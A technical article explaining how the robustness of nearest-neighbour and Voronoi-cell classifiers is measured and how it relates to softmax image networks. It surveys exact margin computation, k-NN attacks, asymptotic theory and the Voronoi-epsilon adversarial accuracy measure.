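# Nearest-neighbour and Voronoi measures of robustness applied to softmax classifiers

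## The question and the terms it uses

A classifier is a program that gives every input one label from a fixed list, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. Its robustness is how far someone can change an input before the label changes. For the nearest-neighbour rule, an old and simple classifier, geometry gives this distance exactly. The rule gives an input the label of the closest stored example, so the label can only change at flat boundaries halfway between examples, and one can measure the distance to the nearest such boundary. Modern image classifiers are mostly deep neural networks. A network computes learned features from the input and uses them to choose a label, and the positions of the examples no longer determine the boundaries. How much of the nearest-neighbour geometry carries over to such a network, and in which space one should measure it, is much less clear than it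 first appears.

### A network that ends in softmax

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all, so one can treat it as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, called the *input space*. Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs of this size in ten classes.

The network passes this point through a series of layers. All the layers except the last form the *feature map*, written h, which turns the input x into a feature vector z = h(x), a point in *feature space*. Feature space usually has far fewer dimensions than the input. For example, ResNet-50, a widely used image network, turns a picture of about 150,000 numbers into a vector of 2,048. Training determines what those 2,048 coordinates represent.

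What remains is the *softmax layer*. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, describe a deep network as a linear classifier that acts on learned features, and the softmax layer is that linear classifier. For each class k it holds a weight vector w_k and a number b_k, and it gives the class the score w_k·z + b_k. (The dot means: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the products.) These scores also go by the name of logits. To get probabilities, the layer raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

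p_k = exp(w_k·z + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·z + b_j)

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It preserves the order of the scores, so the exponentials affect how confident the output looks but not the label. The label changes only where two classes tie for the highest score. These ties lie on flat surfaces in feature space because the scores are linear in z, but the corresponding surfaces in input space can have almost any shape because h is nonlinear.

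### Nearest neighbours and their cells

The *1-NN* rule keeps the whole training set and gives each new input the label of the closest training point. *k-NN* chooses the label by a vote among the k closest points. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) gives the usual definition, with straight-line distance and a simple majority. Both rules involve hardly any learning, so for a given training set their predictions depend almost entirely on the choice of distance.

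The *Voronoi cell* of a training point is the set of positions closer to that point than to any other training point. The cells fill the space and meet at flat walls halfway between neighbours. 1-NN gives every position in a cell the label of that cell's training point. The region for "dog" is therefore the union of the cells around the dog pictures, and the decision boundary is made up of the walls between cells with different labels.

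Defining a Voronoi cell requires only a set of sites and a distance. The sites can be training images, with pixel distance between them, or ten points in feature space, one per class. Much of the confusion about softmax networks and nearest neighbours comes from this freedom.

### Small changes and how to measure them

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of the change. The l2 norm is its straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The l-infinity norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. If an attacker may change the input by at most epsilon (ε), the permitted changes form a ball around the input. In two dimensions, this ball is a circle for l2 and a square for l-infinity.

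For CIFAR-10 the usual l-infinity budget is 8/255, on a scale where each of an image's 3,072 numbers runs from 0 to 1. Each number may therefore change by up to about three per cent of its range. If they all change by the full 8/255, the l2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) uses this value as the l2 budget for its comparison. The l2 ball of this radius contains the whole l-infinity ball, but it also contains many other changes, including much larger ones confined to a handful of pixels.

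The *input margin* is the smallest change to an input, measured in a stated norm, that changes the predicted label. Its value depends on the norm, so a margin given without one means little. Suppose a 1-NN classifier has two training points in the plane, one of class A at (0, 0) and one of class B at (2, 2). The decision boundary is the line x + y = 2, and (1, 1) is the closest point on it to (0, 0) in both l2 and l-infinity. The margin at (0, 0) is √2, about 1.41, in l2 and 1 in l-infinity.

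The exact margin of a deep network is usually infeasible to compute, so researchers bound it from above and below. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because the margin can be no larger than the change the attack used. Failed attacks don't establish any bound. A verification method gives a lower bound, a distance within which no attack can succeed.

The usual measure of robustness over a whole data set is *standard adversarial accuracy*, the share of points that keep the correct label everywhere within the ball of radius ε around them. Hagai and Weiss illustrate it with four points and two straight lines. Both lines separate the classes, so both have an ordinary (or "clean") accuracy of 100 per cent. One line cuts through the circle of radius ε around one point, so its adversarial accuracy is 75 per cent.

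The most common defence is *adversarial training*. Standard training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse, on clean inputs. In adversarial training each step begins with an attack. The procedure searches the ball around a training input for the change that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights so as to lower the loss on the changed input. In symbols, with θ for the weights, y for the correct label and δ for the change:

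minimise over θ the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

Adversarial training helps a good deal against the kind of attack used in training, but gives little assurance against other kinds. Hagai and Weiss attacked a publicly available CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained against l-infinity changes of 8/255, with l2 changes of similar overall size. Its adversarial accuracy fell below 5 per cent.

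### Where the question comes from

The question comes from the closing discussion of *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, a short theoretical paper by Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2023). They consider an attacker who must stay within both the ε-ball around a data point and that point's Voronoi cell, and prove that 1-NN is the most robust classifier against this attacker on the training data. When ε is small enough, the cell adds no further restriction, so standard adversarial accuracy also measures agreement with 1-NN. They therefore remark that many defences "unknowingly try to make locally the same predictions" as a 1-NN classifier.

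Kim and colleagues also note that many defended models are softmax classifiers, which make their final decision on trained features. They reason that if these models tend towards 1-NN, which depends only on distances in input space, then those distances should have some effect on the features. They suggest that this might explain why robust models separate classes less sharply and do worse on new data.

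Kim and colleagues added this idea late. In their 2021 preprint, they mention only that robust models often generalise poorly and that the link with 1-NN might be a way to investigate this; they do not discuss softmax or features. The longer passage appears in the version published in January 2023. They argue the point there without measuring any features, and the argument has a gap because the theorem is about labels, and two networks can give the same labels all around the training data through very different features. Kim returned to the question in a doctoral thesis, *On the Significance of Distance in Machine Learning*, which compares distances in feature space with those in input space.

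### Two readings

"Nearest neighbour" has two meanings here. In the robustness results for 1-NN, the sites are training images and the distances are in pixel space. When a softmax layer is described as a kind of nearest-neighbour rule, the sites are a few points in feature space. The robustness of nearest-neighbour rules therefore doesn't imply that softmax networks are robust in the same way, because the two comparisons require different conditions to hold.

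#### The whole network against 1-NN on raw inputs

One can compare the network's output labels with those of 1-NN on raw pixels, ignoring what happens inside the network. For CIFAR-10, the sites are then the 50,000 training images. If the labels matched on every input, the network would have the same exact margins as 1-NN, and there would be no need to examine its features.

For this, the two rules have to agree beyond the training points. Agreement on the training points is easy to achieve. Each training point is its own nearest neighbour, so 1-NN classifies it correctly (as long as no two identical inputs have different labels), and a large network can also fit the training set. Kim and colleagues leave generalisation out of their analysis.

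Hagai and Weiss found that a network and 1-NN can disagree on images that people can hardly tell apart from a training image. They made 45 two-class problems from CIFAR-10, such as dog against frog, and compared 1-NN with networks trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. 1-NN kept the correct label throughout the ball around every training image, in both the l-infinity and l2 norms. The TRADES networks, with the recommended settings, did so for 62 per cent of the training images in l-infinity and 14 per cent in l2. Each of the remaining balls contains at least one point where the network and 1-NN disagree.

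The two rules disagree more clearly on new images. 1-NN classified 75 per cent of the test images correctly, and TRADES 95 per cent. Because there are only two classes, the rules disagree on between 20 and about 30 per cent of the images. The exact figure is perhaps not very reliable. The networks with standard training reached only 86 per cent in the same experiment, which is odd because adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy. 1-NN and those networks disagree on at least about 11 per cent of the images.

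In either case the network is right more often than 1-NN on pixels, so a network that matched 1-NN completely would be less accurate. Hagai and Weiss do not recommend 1-NN on pixels as an image classifier. They expect nearest-neighbour rules to do better in other feature spaces, which leads to the other comparison.

#### The softmax layer as a nearest-site rule

Here one keeps the feature map and treats only the last layer as a nearest-neighbour rule. Each class has one site, or centre, in feature space, and an input gets the label of the centre closest to h(x). Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020) gave an early version of this view in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*. They construct one centre per class from the softmax weights so that the class with the highest score always has the closest centre. A ten-class network then has ten cells, compared with 50,000 for 1-NN on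 the training images. The centres need not be the features of any real image or the average features of their classes. Neural collapse, a tendency of features late in training to gather at evenly spaced class means, can bring the centres and class means together.

The natural measure of robustness in this setting is the *feature margin*, the distance from h(x) to the nearest boundary of the softmax layer's regions. It is easy to compute because the boundaries are flat. But attackers change pixels and cannot edit the feature vector directly, so the feature margin is useful only if distances in feature space are informative about distances in input space.

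Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, encounter the same difficulty with networks whose last step is explicitly a nearest-site rule, with learned "prototypes" as the sites. The rule's guarantee holds in the space that contains the prototypes. If that is feature space and the feature map is unconstrained, an arbitrarily small change to the input can produce an arbitrarily large change in the features.

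Let x₁ be a photograph of a dog and x₂ a photograph of a crab, with feature vectors that are far apart. Engstrom and colleagues start from a picture like x₁ and adjust its pixels step by step until its features are as close as possible to those of x₂. With a network from standard training, the resulting picture, x₁′, still looks almost exactly like the dog, but its feature vector is nearly that of the crab. So x₁′ is close to x₁ in pixels but far from it in features, and far from x₂ in pixels but close to it in features.

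The two mismatches affect different inferences. The pair of dogs shows that the feature margin alone cannot guarantee robustness to small pixel changes. The dog's feature vector may sit deep inside the region for "dog", and a barely visible change to the pixels can still carry it across the boundary. Excluding this requires a limit on how much the feature map can stretch a distance, which its *Lipschitz constant* expresses. The dog that passes for a crab does not affect such a guarantee, but it shows that pictures with neighbouring feature vectors may have nothing in common, so a small feature margin does not prove that a small change of pixels is enough to cross the boundary.

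## Measuring the robustness of nearest-neighbour classifiers on raw inputs

The input margin of 1-NN is easy to compute for one pair of training points. But an image data set has tens of thousands of training points, and the closest place where the label changes is often a corner where many walls meet. The main difficulty is combining the pairs without listing every corner.

### The distance to one wall

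Let x be an input that 1-NN correctly labels as class A, a a training point of class A, and b a training point of any other class. Write |v| for the straight-line length of v. A change δ brings x at least as close to b as to a when

|x + δ − b|² ≤ |x + δ − a|²

Both sides contain |δ|² once multiplied out, and these two terms cancel. This leaves

δ·(b − a) ≥ (|x − b|² − |x − a|²) / 2

The condition is linear in δ, so its boundary is flat. This boundary is the *bisector* of a and b, the set of points equally far from both. The shortest way to reach it is to move in the direction b − a, and the distance is

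(|x − b|² − |x − a|²) / (2|a − b|)

If x is already closer to b than to a, the numerator is negative and the attacker has nothing to do for this pair.

The cancellation works because both distances use the same fixed metric. If the classifier compared feature vectors instead, the boundary between a and b would be flat only in feature space, like the boundaries of a softmax layer. Certificates for nearest-prototype networks use the same formula, with learned prototypes as a and b, but because these networks compare features, the certificates need an extra step to translate the result from feature space to pixel space.

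### All the walls at once

To have its label changed, x must end up closer to some b than to every training point of class A. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* turns this into one optimisation problem for each other-class point b:

minimise |δ|² subject to δ·(b − a) ≥ (|x − b|² − |x − a|²) / 2 for every a in class A

This is a convex quadratic program, which minimises a convex quadratic function under linear constraints, and standard algorithms solve it in polynomial time. The smallest |δ| over all b is the exact input margin. Each program computes the distance to a region slightly larger than b's Voronoi cell, because it omits the constraints that an input be closer to b than to other points outside class A. The minimum is still correct, because an input closer to one of those points also has the wrong label.

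Constructing the Voronoi diagram and measuring the distance to each cell is infeasible for images, because the computation required grows roughly as n to the power d/2 for n points in d dimensions. The quadratic programs avoid this because they don't require listing the corners of a cell. For networks of ReLU units (units that replace negative values by zero), finding the exact margin is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

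The programs rely on flat boundaries between cells and on stored training points, which supply the list of constraints, and a network has no such list.

A cheaper calculation gives a lower bound. To enter b's region, x has to cross the bisector between b and each class-A point, so the cost is at least the distance to the farthest of these bisectors. The attacker can choose b, which gives

margin ≥ min over b of max over a of (|x − b|² − |x − a|²) / (2|a − b|)

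with negative values counted as zero. The same bound comes out of the dual problem, a companion optimisation in which each class-A point has a non-negative weight. Any choice of weights, made separately for each b, gives a valid lower bound, and putting all the weight on one point gives the distance to its bisector. In the other direction, any δ that satisfies the constraints for some b is a successful attack and so gives an upper bound. For 1-NN the best attack and the best lower bound meet at the exact margin.

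Suppose class A has points at (0, 0) and (1, 0.5), class B has a point at (2, 0), and the input x is at (0.5, 0). The squared distance from x to the class-B point is 2.25.

- For the class-A point (0, 0), the squared distance from x is 0.25 and the distance to the bisector is (2.25 − 0.25) / (2 × 2) = 0.5.
- For the class-A point (1, 0.5), the squared distance is 0.5 and the distance to the bisector is (2.25 − 0.5) / (2 × 1.118) = 0.783.

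The bound would be 0.5 with (0, 0) alone, but it is 0.783 with both points. It is exact here because the shortest move to the second bisector ends at (1.2, −0.35), which is already past the first bisector, so both constraints hold. An attacker who moves straight from x towards the class-B point has to go 0.875 before the label changes.

Adding a third class-A point at (1, −0.5) leaves the lower bound unchanged, because its bisector is also 0.783 away. But the attacker now has to cross both bisectors, and the closest position beyond both is the corner where they meet, at (1.375, 0). The exact margin rises to 0.875, so the bound is now about 11 per cent too low.

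The attacker's norm can differ from the classifier's metric. If 1-NN uses Euclidean distance but the attack is limited in l-infinity norm, the boundaries between Voronoi cells are still flat, and the margin can be computed with a linear program instead of a quadratic one. In the original example with two class-A points, the l-infinity margin is 0.583.

### How well this works on images

*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* tests the method on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in the same format. For each digit, there are about 54,000 training points of other classes, each with its own quadratic program. The algorithm starts with the closest of these points and uses the bisector bound to discard any that cannot improve on the best attack so far. On average, it solves only 2.5 programs per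 digit.

The table shows average l2 distances for 100 correctly classified test images and the total time for all 100.

| Method | Result | MNIST | Time | Fashion-MNIST | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisector bound | lower bound | 1.370 | 102 s | 1.073 | 101 s |
| All necessary programs | exact | 1.491 | 178 s | 1.128 | 131 s |
| Ten closest other-class points only | upper bound | 1.491 | 108 s | 1.128 | 66 s |
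| Attack on a smoothed copy of 1-NN | upper bound | 1.616 | 164 s | 1.264 | 146 s |
| Straight line to a nearby other-class point, best of ten | upper bound | 1.755 | 512 s | 1.413 | 504 s |
| Straight line to the mean of another class | upper bound | 4.561 | 41 s | 4.179 | 39 s |

The bisector bound underestimates the margin by 8 per cent on MNIST and 5 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. This is surprisingly close, given that the bound uses only one bisector and the solution to a typical program lies at the intersection of about 50. The straight-line attacks do worse, although earlier work had treated the straight line to another training point as optimal. Even the best of ten overestimates the MNIST margin by 18 per cent, and the error can be arbitrarily large for some arrangements of points.

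The same paper compares 1-NN with a small four-layer image network under l-infinity changes of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. On clean MNIST digits, 1-NN misclassifies 3.4 per cent and the network 1.1 per cent. Under attack, the error of 1-NN rises to 27 per cent, and that figure is exact. The network's error rises to at least 82 per cent, and a verification method could not guarantee the label of a single test image. On Fashion-MNIST, the errors under attack are much closer, at 78 per cent for 1-NN and at least 82 per cent for the network.

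These results don't show that 1-NN is more robust than networks in general. The paper mentions no adversarial training for the network, so the comparison is with an undefended network. The paper also doesn't claim that 1-NN is the better model, and it predicts that 1-NN's clean error will be too high on harder datasets such as CIFAR-10.

### When k neighbours vote

With k-NN the label depends on k training points, so the plane (or the 784-dimensional space) needs a finer division. An *order-k Voronoi cell* is the set of all positions that share the same k nearest training points. Its walls are still pieces of bisectors between pairs of training points, and the vote is the same everywhere inside it. The input margin is the distance from x to the closest order-k cell with a different majority.

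The difficulty is the number of cells. With 10,000 training points and k = 3, there are about 167 billion sets of three points. Many of these sets have empty cells, but finding out which ones requires checking them, and solving a program for every set is infeasible.

In *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021) instead search outwards from x, using their algorithm GeoAdEx.

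1. Find the order-k cell that contains x, compute the distance from x to each of its walls, and put the walls in a queue with the closest first.
2. Take the closest wall from the queue and look at the cell behind it.
3. If that cell has a different majority label, stop. The distance to the wall is the input margin.
4. Otherwise add the walls of the new cell to the queue and go back to step 2.

A straight line from x to the nearest position with a different label crosses only walls that are at most as far from x as the end of the line. The search therefore reaches every cell along the line before it can stop at anything farther away, so it finds the closest change of label. If time runs out, the distance to the last wall taken from the queue is a lower bound on the margin, and the distance to the closest label-changing wall found so far is an upper bound.

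Crossing a wall swaps one of the k nearest points for a new one, so a cell has at most k(n − k) neighbours. Sitawarin and colleagues also prove that the new point must be a neighbour, in the ordinary Voronoi diagram, of at least one of the k points that define the current cell. In high dimensions even the ordinary neighbours take a lot of computation to find, so the practical version considers only a fixed number of training points close to each of the k. This version can miss cells, so it loses both the optimality guarantee and the lower bound. But it checks each label-changing wall against all the relevant bisectors, so the attacks it returns are real.

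Their experiments use this practical version on seven data sets: Australian, Covtype, Diabetes, Fourclass, Letters, a synthetic Gaussian set, and two classes of Fashion-MNIST. The comparison includes three earlier attacks:

- the quadratic-programming method, with shortcuts for k above 1;
- the generic attack from *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019), which also goes through cells of other classes and which its own authors describe as sometimes slow;
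- an attack by Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) that replaces the vote with a smooth function and follows its gradient.

Compared with the best of these on each data set, GeoAdEx shortened the average successful change by 11 per cent for k = 3, 8 per cent for k = 5 and 4 per cent for k = 7. The largest reductions, about 25 per cent, were on Covtype and Diabetes at k = 3. On the Fashion-MNIST pair, the only image data among the seven data sets, the reduction was 3 per cent at k = 3 and 1 per cent at k = 5.

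At k = 7 the smoothed attack did slightly better than GeoAdEx on three data sets. This is odd, because GeoAdEx starts from the result of that attack and should only improve on it. The differences are smaller than the reported confidence intervals, so they may come from different random splits or settings.

GeoAdEx gains most where the classes are mixed together, because small cells of another class are then likely to lie close to x and the other methods can miss them. It is slower, in some cases taking ten times as long as the next-best attack. On Australian and Diabetes, with only about one second per input, at least one older attack was both faster and better. With longer runs, GeoAdEx led by 10 per cent on Australian, 15 per cent on Covtype and 20 per cent on Diabetes, while the older attacks hardly improved.

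For a lower bound at larger k, the primal-dual approach is more useful because it never enumerates the sets. With two classes and k = 3, class B needs two of the three nearest points to win the vote, so one class-A point may remain. For each class-B point b, one can therefore ignore the farthest bisector and use the distance to the second farthest. The bound is the second-smallest of these distances over all b. For general odd k, both ranks become (k + 1)/2. The amount of computation does not depend on k.

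However, the bound loosens quickly as k grows. For the digits 0 and 8 from MNIST, the average lower bound falls from 2.27 at k = 1 to 2.18 at k = 9, while the best attack distance rises from 2.49 to 3.79. At k = 9 the attack distance is 73 per cent above the lower bound. The rise in attack distance therefore does not establish that voting makes the classifier more robust, because the bounds are also consistent with a true margin that barely changes or even shrinks.

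### What happens as the training set grows

An exact margin applies only to the training set used to compute it. Whether more data makes nearest-neighbour rules robust depends mainly on whether the label is certain at each input.

#### Uncertain labels

Identical inputs can have different labels, as when two doctors disagree about the same scan. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has label 1 rather than 0. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, prove that if η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, then for any fixed k the margin of k-NN at x shrinks to zero as the training set grows. They assume that the inputs have a density and that η is continuous around x.

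This happens because a rare combination of labels becomes likely to appear somewhere near x as the training set grows. If η is 0.9 near x and k is 3, three neighbouring training points all have the minority label with probability 0.001. Once the training set is dense enough to place 3,000 separate groups of three very close to x, the chance that at least one group has only minority labels is about 95 per cent. The attacker can then change the prediction by moving x the short distance to that group.

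This cannot be detected from accuracy alone. If η is 0.9 everywhere, the margin of 1-NN disappears as the data grow, while its accuracy approaches 82 per cent, against 90 per cent for the best possible rule (the *Bayes classifier*, which always picks the more probable label).

Wang and colleagues show that when k is at least of the order of √(d n log n), where n is the number of training points and d is their dimension, chance effects in the training data average out and k-NN becomes robust wherever the Bayes classifier is. This k can be very large. In one of their experiments, which separates the digits 1 and 7 using 2,000 training images of 784 pixels, √(d n log n) is about 3,450, more than the number of images. They agree that such a k is impractical, and leave open whether robustness requires it.

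Their alternative is to clean the training set and then use 1-NN. The procedure keeps the points whose own label and nearby labels agree with a confident local vote, then as many others as possible while keeping points with opposite labels more than r apart. For an input within τ of one of the confidently labelled points, they state a margin of at least r − 2τ. This bound seems too large. If only one point of each class remains, and the two are slightly more than r apart, the decision boundary is halfway between them, so the separation alone guarantees only r/2 − τ. Their proof bounds the distance to points with the opposite label, which is about twice the distance to the boundary.

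The cleaned 1-NN resisted attacks better than ordinary 1-NN on a two-dimensional toy set and on abalone shell measurements. On the digits 1 and 7, it was slightly worse for small attacks and better for large ones. These experiments predate the exact method and include straight-line attacks, so the true accuracies under attack may well be lower than reported. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* also removes training points in advance and finds that one pruned set improves the robustness of many classifiers.

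#### Certain labels and separated classes

The theorem about vanishing margins does not apply when each input has only one possible label. Wang and colleagues show that, in this case, k-NN with fixed k becomes robust well inside a class. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) studies how dense the training set has to be. It models each class as a *manifold*, a smooth curved surface of low dimension inside the much larger input space, and assumes that the surfaces of different classes do not touch.

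Let R be half the smallest gap between two classes. Let s measure how densely the training set covers the classes, so that every possible clean input has a training point of its own class within distance s. The result is that 1-NN gives the correct label everywhere within ε of the data if

s ≤ 2(R − ε)

An attacked input is at most ε from its own class, so it is at most ε + s from a training point of that class. It is at least 2R − ε from every training point of another class. The classifier assigns the correct label if ε + s is no larger than 2R − ε, which rearranges to the condition above.

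This argument relies on a fixed metric and stored points, but not on flat walls between cells. It works in any of the usual norms, as long as 1-NN uses the same norm that limits the attack. The proof adds distances along the path from clean input to attacked input to training point, so they must all be measured in the same metric. With feature distances, the first step would fail because ε limits only the change in pixels.

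Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare 1-NN with an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees the correct label only in balls of radius R around the training points. This idealised method needs s ≤ R − ε, which means training data twice as dense as 1-NN needs. When each class is a flat sheet of dimension m, it can need at least 2^(m/2) times as many training points as 1-NN, or about a thousand times as many for m = 20. 1-NN needs fewer points because, when the data are dense along a sheet, each Voronoi cell is narrow along the sheet and long in the directions leading away from it, so the cells cover regions that the balls miss. Adversarial training with Voronoi constraints is based on the same observation.

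The comparison is probably unfair to real networks. The idealised method may assign any label outside its balls, whereas a real network usually keeps each ball's label for some distance beyond it. The condition on s is also hard to meet, because the number of training points it requires grows exponentially with m. If the condition held for any positive ε on Hagai and Weiss's pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, 1-NN would label every clean image correctly. But 1-NN mislabelled a quarter of the test images, so either the training images are too sparse or the classes are not separated in pixel space.

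The choice of metric also determines which attacks 1-NN can resist. With dense data, its boundary approaches the surface midway between the classes, as measured in the chosen metric. For two classes on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 501 dimensions, the l2 midway surface is 0.15 from each sphere. The l-infinity midway surface comes within an l2 distance of about 0.033 of the inner sphere, so a rule that is ideal against l-infinity attacks would be weak against l2 attacks.

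#### The best that any rule can do

If there is no gap between the classes, some inputs lie close to the boundary however much data one has. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, calculate how much error this makes unavoidable. They take the error rate under l2 attacks of size ε and subtract the Bayes classifier's error rate on clean inputs. Up to a factor of two, the difference equals the excess error on clean inputs plus the share of inputs within ε of the classifier's boundary.

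Their assumptions are that inputs fill the unit cube with a density bounded above and below, that η has smoothness β, and that the share of inputs with η within t of one half is at most proportional to t^α. For β = 1, η changes at most in proportion to the distance moved. If η is equally smooth in all directions and αβ is below 1, the smallest worst-case excess error that any method can guarantee from n examples is of the order

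n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

More data reduces the first term, but the second remains even if one knows the distribution exactly. The second term is ε^0.75 when β = 1 and α = 1/2, and becomes proportional to ε when αβ is above 1.

In high dimensions, the first term shrinks very slowly as data is added. For CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 dimensions, halving it with the same β and α would take about 2^2049 times as much data. Real photographs do not fill the cube evenly, so this figure does not predict how much data image classifiers need. But it shows that general smoothness is too weak an assumption to explain success on images, and that an explanation needs something like the low-dimensional surfaces of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell.

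Zhang and colleagues also prove that accuracy and robustness can conflict. For β at most 1, αβ below 1 and a certain range of attack sizes, no method that achieves the best rate on clean inputs also achieves the best rate under attack. In their one-dimensional example, with β = 1, α = 1/2 and ε = n^(−1/2), the excess error under attack can fall as n^(−3/8), but only as n^(−1/3) if the method must also achieve the best rate on clean inputs. With a million examples, the second error is about 1.8 times the first, ignoring constants.

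The method that reaches these rates fits small polynomials to η in separate boxes and is not a nearest-neighbour rule. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 569 breast tumours described by three measurements, each rescaled to the range 0 to 1. Averaged over attack sizes from 0 to 0.08, its error was 6.4 per cent, compared with 6.8 and 7.0 per cent for two adversarially trained networks, 8.9 per cent for k-NN on a pruned training set, and 9.6 per cent for the cleaned 1-NN of Wang and colleagues. Both nearest-neighbour rules were worse at every attack size, including zero, so at least part of their disadvantage is inaccuracy on unattacked inputs.

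## Attacks limited to Voronoi cells, and what they imply for trained networks

The input margin of 1-NN varies between training points, but standard adversarial accuracy uses one radius ε for all of them. If ε is large, the resulting requirements on a classifier contradict each other. Kim and colleagues proposed an extra limit on the attacker to avoid this contradiction, and from that proposal they concluded that robust networks imitate 1-NN.

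### Why large balls conflict

In their two-dimensional example, a data point of class A lies at (1, 1) and one of class B at (2, 1), so the l2 distance between them is 1. With ε = 0.5, the balls around the two points touch only at (1.5, 1). With ε = 1.0, each ball contains the other data point, so a classifier that outputs A throughout the ball around (1, 1) must mislabel (2, 1). Its accuracy under attack on this pair can still be 50 per cent, while a classifier that labels both data points correctly scores zero, because the attacker can move each point to the position of the other.

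Between these two radii, for example at ε = 0.7, the balls share a lens-shaped region that cannot have both labels. At most one of the points can therefore be robust, but a classifier can still label both points correctly.

A small ε avoids the conflict but leaves out larger changes that should also be harmless. Another data point in the example, at (−2, 1), is far from the other class, but with ε = 0.5 a classifier still counts as robust at this point if its label changes 0.6 away. Kim and colleagues point to an attack that changes pixel values a lot but has little effect on what the picture shows, and that fools even models with certified robustness at small ε.

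### The measure and its two main properties

Kim and colleagues let the attacker move a data point x to any position that is within ε of x and closer to x than to any other data point. *Voronoi-epsilon adversarial accuracy* is the share of data points for which the classifier gives the correct label at every such position. Voronoi cells don't overlap, so the permitted regions don't either, however large ε is. In the example, the attacker can move (1, 1) towards (2, 1) but must stop just short of (1.5, 1).

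The attacker also has to stay out of the cells of other data points with the same label. If a position x′ within ε of x lies in the cell of another data point z, then x′ is closer to z than to x, so it belongs to the region permitted for z. Every position within ε of the data (apart from the walls between cells) therefore belongs to exactly one permitted region, and its required label is that of the nearest data point. So a classifier scores 100 per cent at a given ε exactly when it agrees with 1-NN at all of these positions.

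For small ε, the new measure equals standard adversarial accuracy. Let d_min be the smallest distance between any two data points, and let ε be less than d_min/2. For any x′ within ε of x, and any other data point z, the triangle inequality gives

d(x′, z) ≥ d(x, z) − d(x, x′) ≥ d_min − ε > ε ≥ d(x, x′)

So x′ is closer to x than to z. The whole ball lies inside the cell, and the extra limit excludes no point in the ball. The proof works for any metric. In the example, d_min is 1, and ε must be strictly less than 0.5 because at 0.5 the two balls share a point.

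Only 1-NN keeps a perfect score as ε grows without limit. It gives every position in a cell the label of that cell's data point, so it scores 100 per cent at every ε. A larger ε only gives the attacker more options, so a classifier's score cannot rise with ε, and any classifier that scores 100 per cent in the limit must do so at every ε. Every position off the walls is a finite distance from its cell's data point, so it lies in that point's permitted region once ε is large enough, and the classifier must give it the same label as 1-NN does.

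The theorem's exception for walls is harmless in l2, where walls are flat and have no volume. In l-infinity, walls can be thick regions in which the theorem does not determine the label. For example, every position (t, 3) with t between −1 and 3 is at distance 3 from both (0, 0) and (2, 0).

### How much the theorem establishes

The theorem nearly follows from the choice of region alone. Suppose a classifier g labels the data correctly, and the input space is divided among the data points so that each point's region contains only inputs to which g assigns that point's label. An attacker who has to stay within a data point's region cannot change g's output, and by the same argument as before, g is the only classifier with a perfect score in the limit. In the original theorem, that classifier is 1-NN because the regions are its own Voronoi cells.

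Kim and colleagues' measure needs no reference classifier, which they present as an advantage over earlier proposals based on the Bayes classifier. But the choice of distance plays much the same role as a reference classifier. They note in the preprint that the distance may even be learned, and each distance makes a different 1-NN rule optimal under the measure. The theorem is therefore not evidence that 1-NN on pixels is a good standard of robustness.

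The equality at small ε is more informative because it concerns a measure that researchers already use. However, its condition is stricter than it looks because d_min includes pairs from the same class, so two nearly identical pictures of one object are enough to bring d_min close to zero.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured such distances in l-infinity, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs in nine classes). They then repeated the measurements after giving all images random labels. An image's nearest neighbour usually gets a different random label, so these figures approximate the distance to the nearest training image of any class.

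| Data set | Usual ε | Test image to other-class training image: smallest | Average | Test image to any training image (approximate): smallest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 | 0.990 | 0.290 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 | 0.479 | 0.098 | 0.475 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 | 0.274 | 0.102 | 0.271 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 | 0.492 | 0.000 | 0.483 |

When labels are assigned at random, the smallest distance between training images with different labels is 0.231 for MNIST, 0.125 for CIFAR-10, 0.012 for SVHN and zero for Restricted ImageNet, which contains exact duplicates. d_min is at most these values, so the condition ε < d_min/2 fails for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. It may hold for CIFAR-10, and it holds narrowly, if at all, for MNIST.

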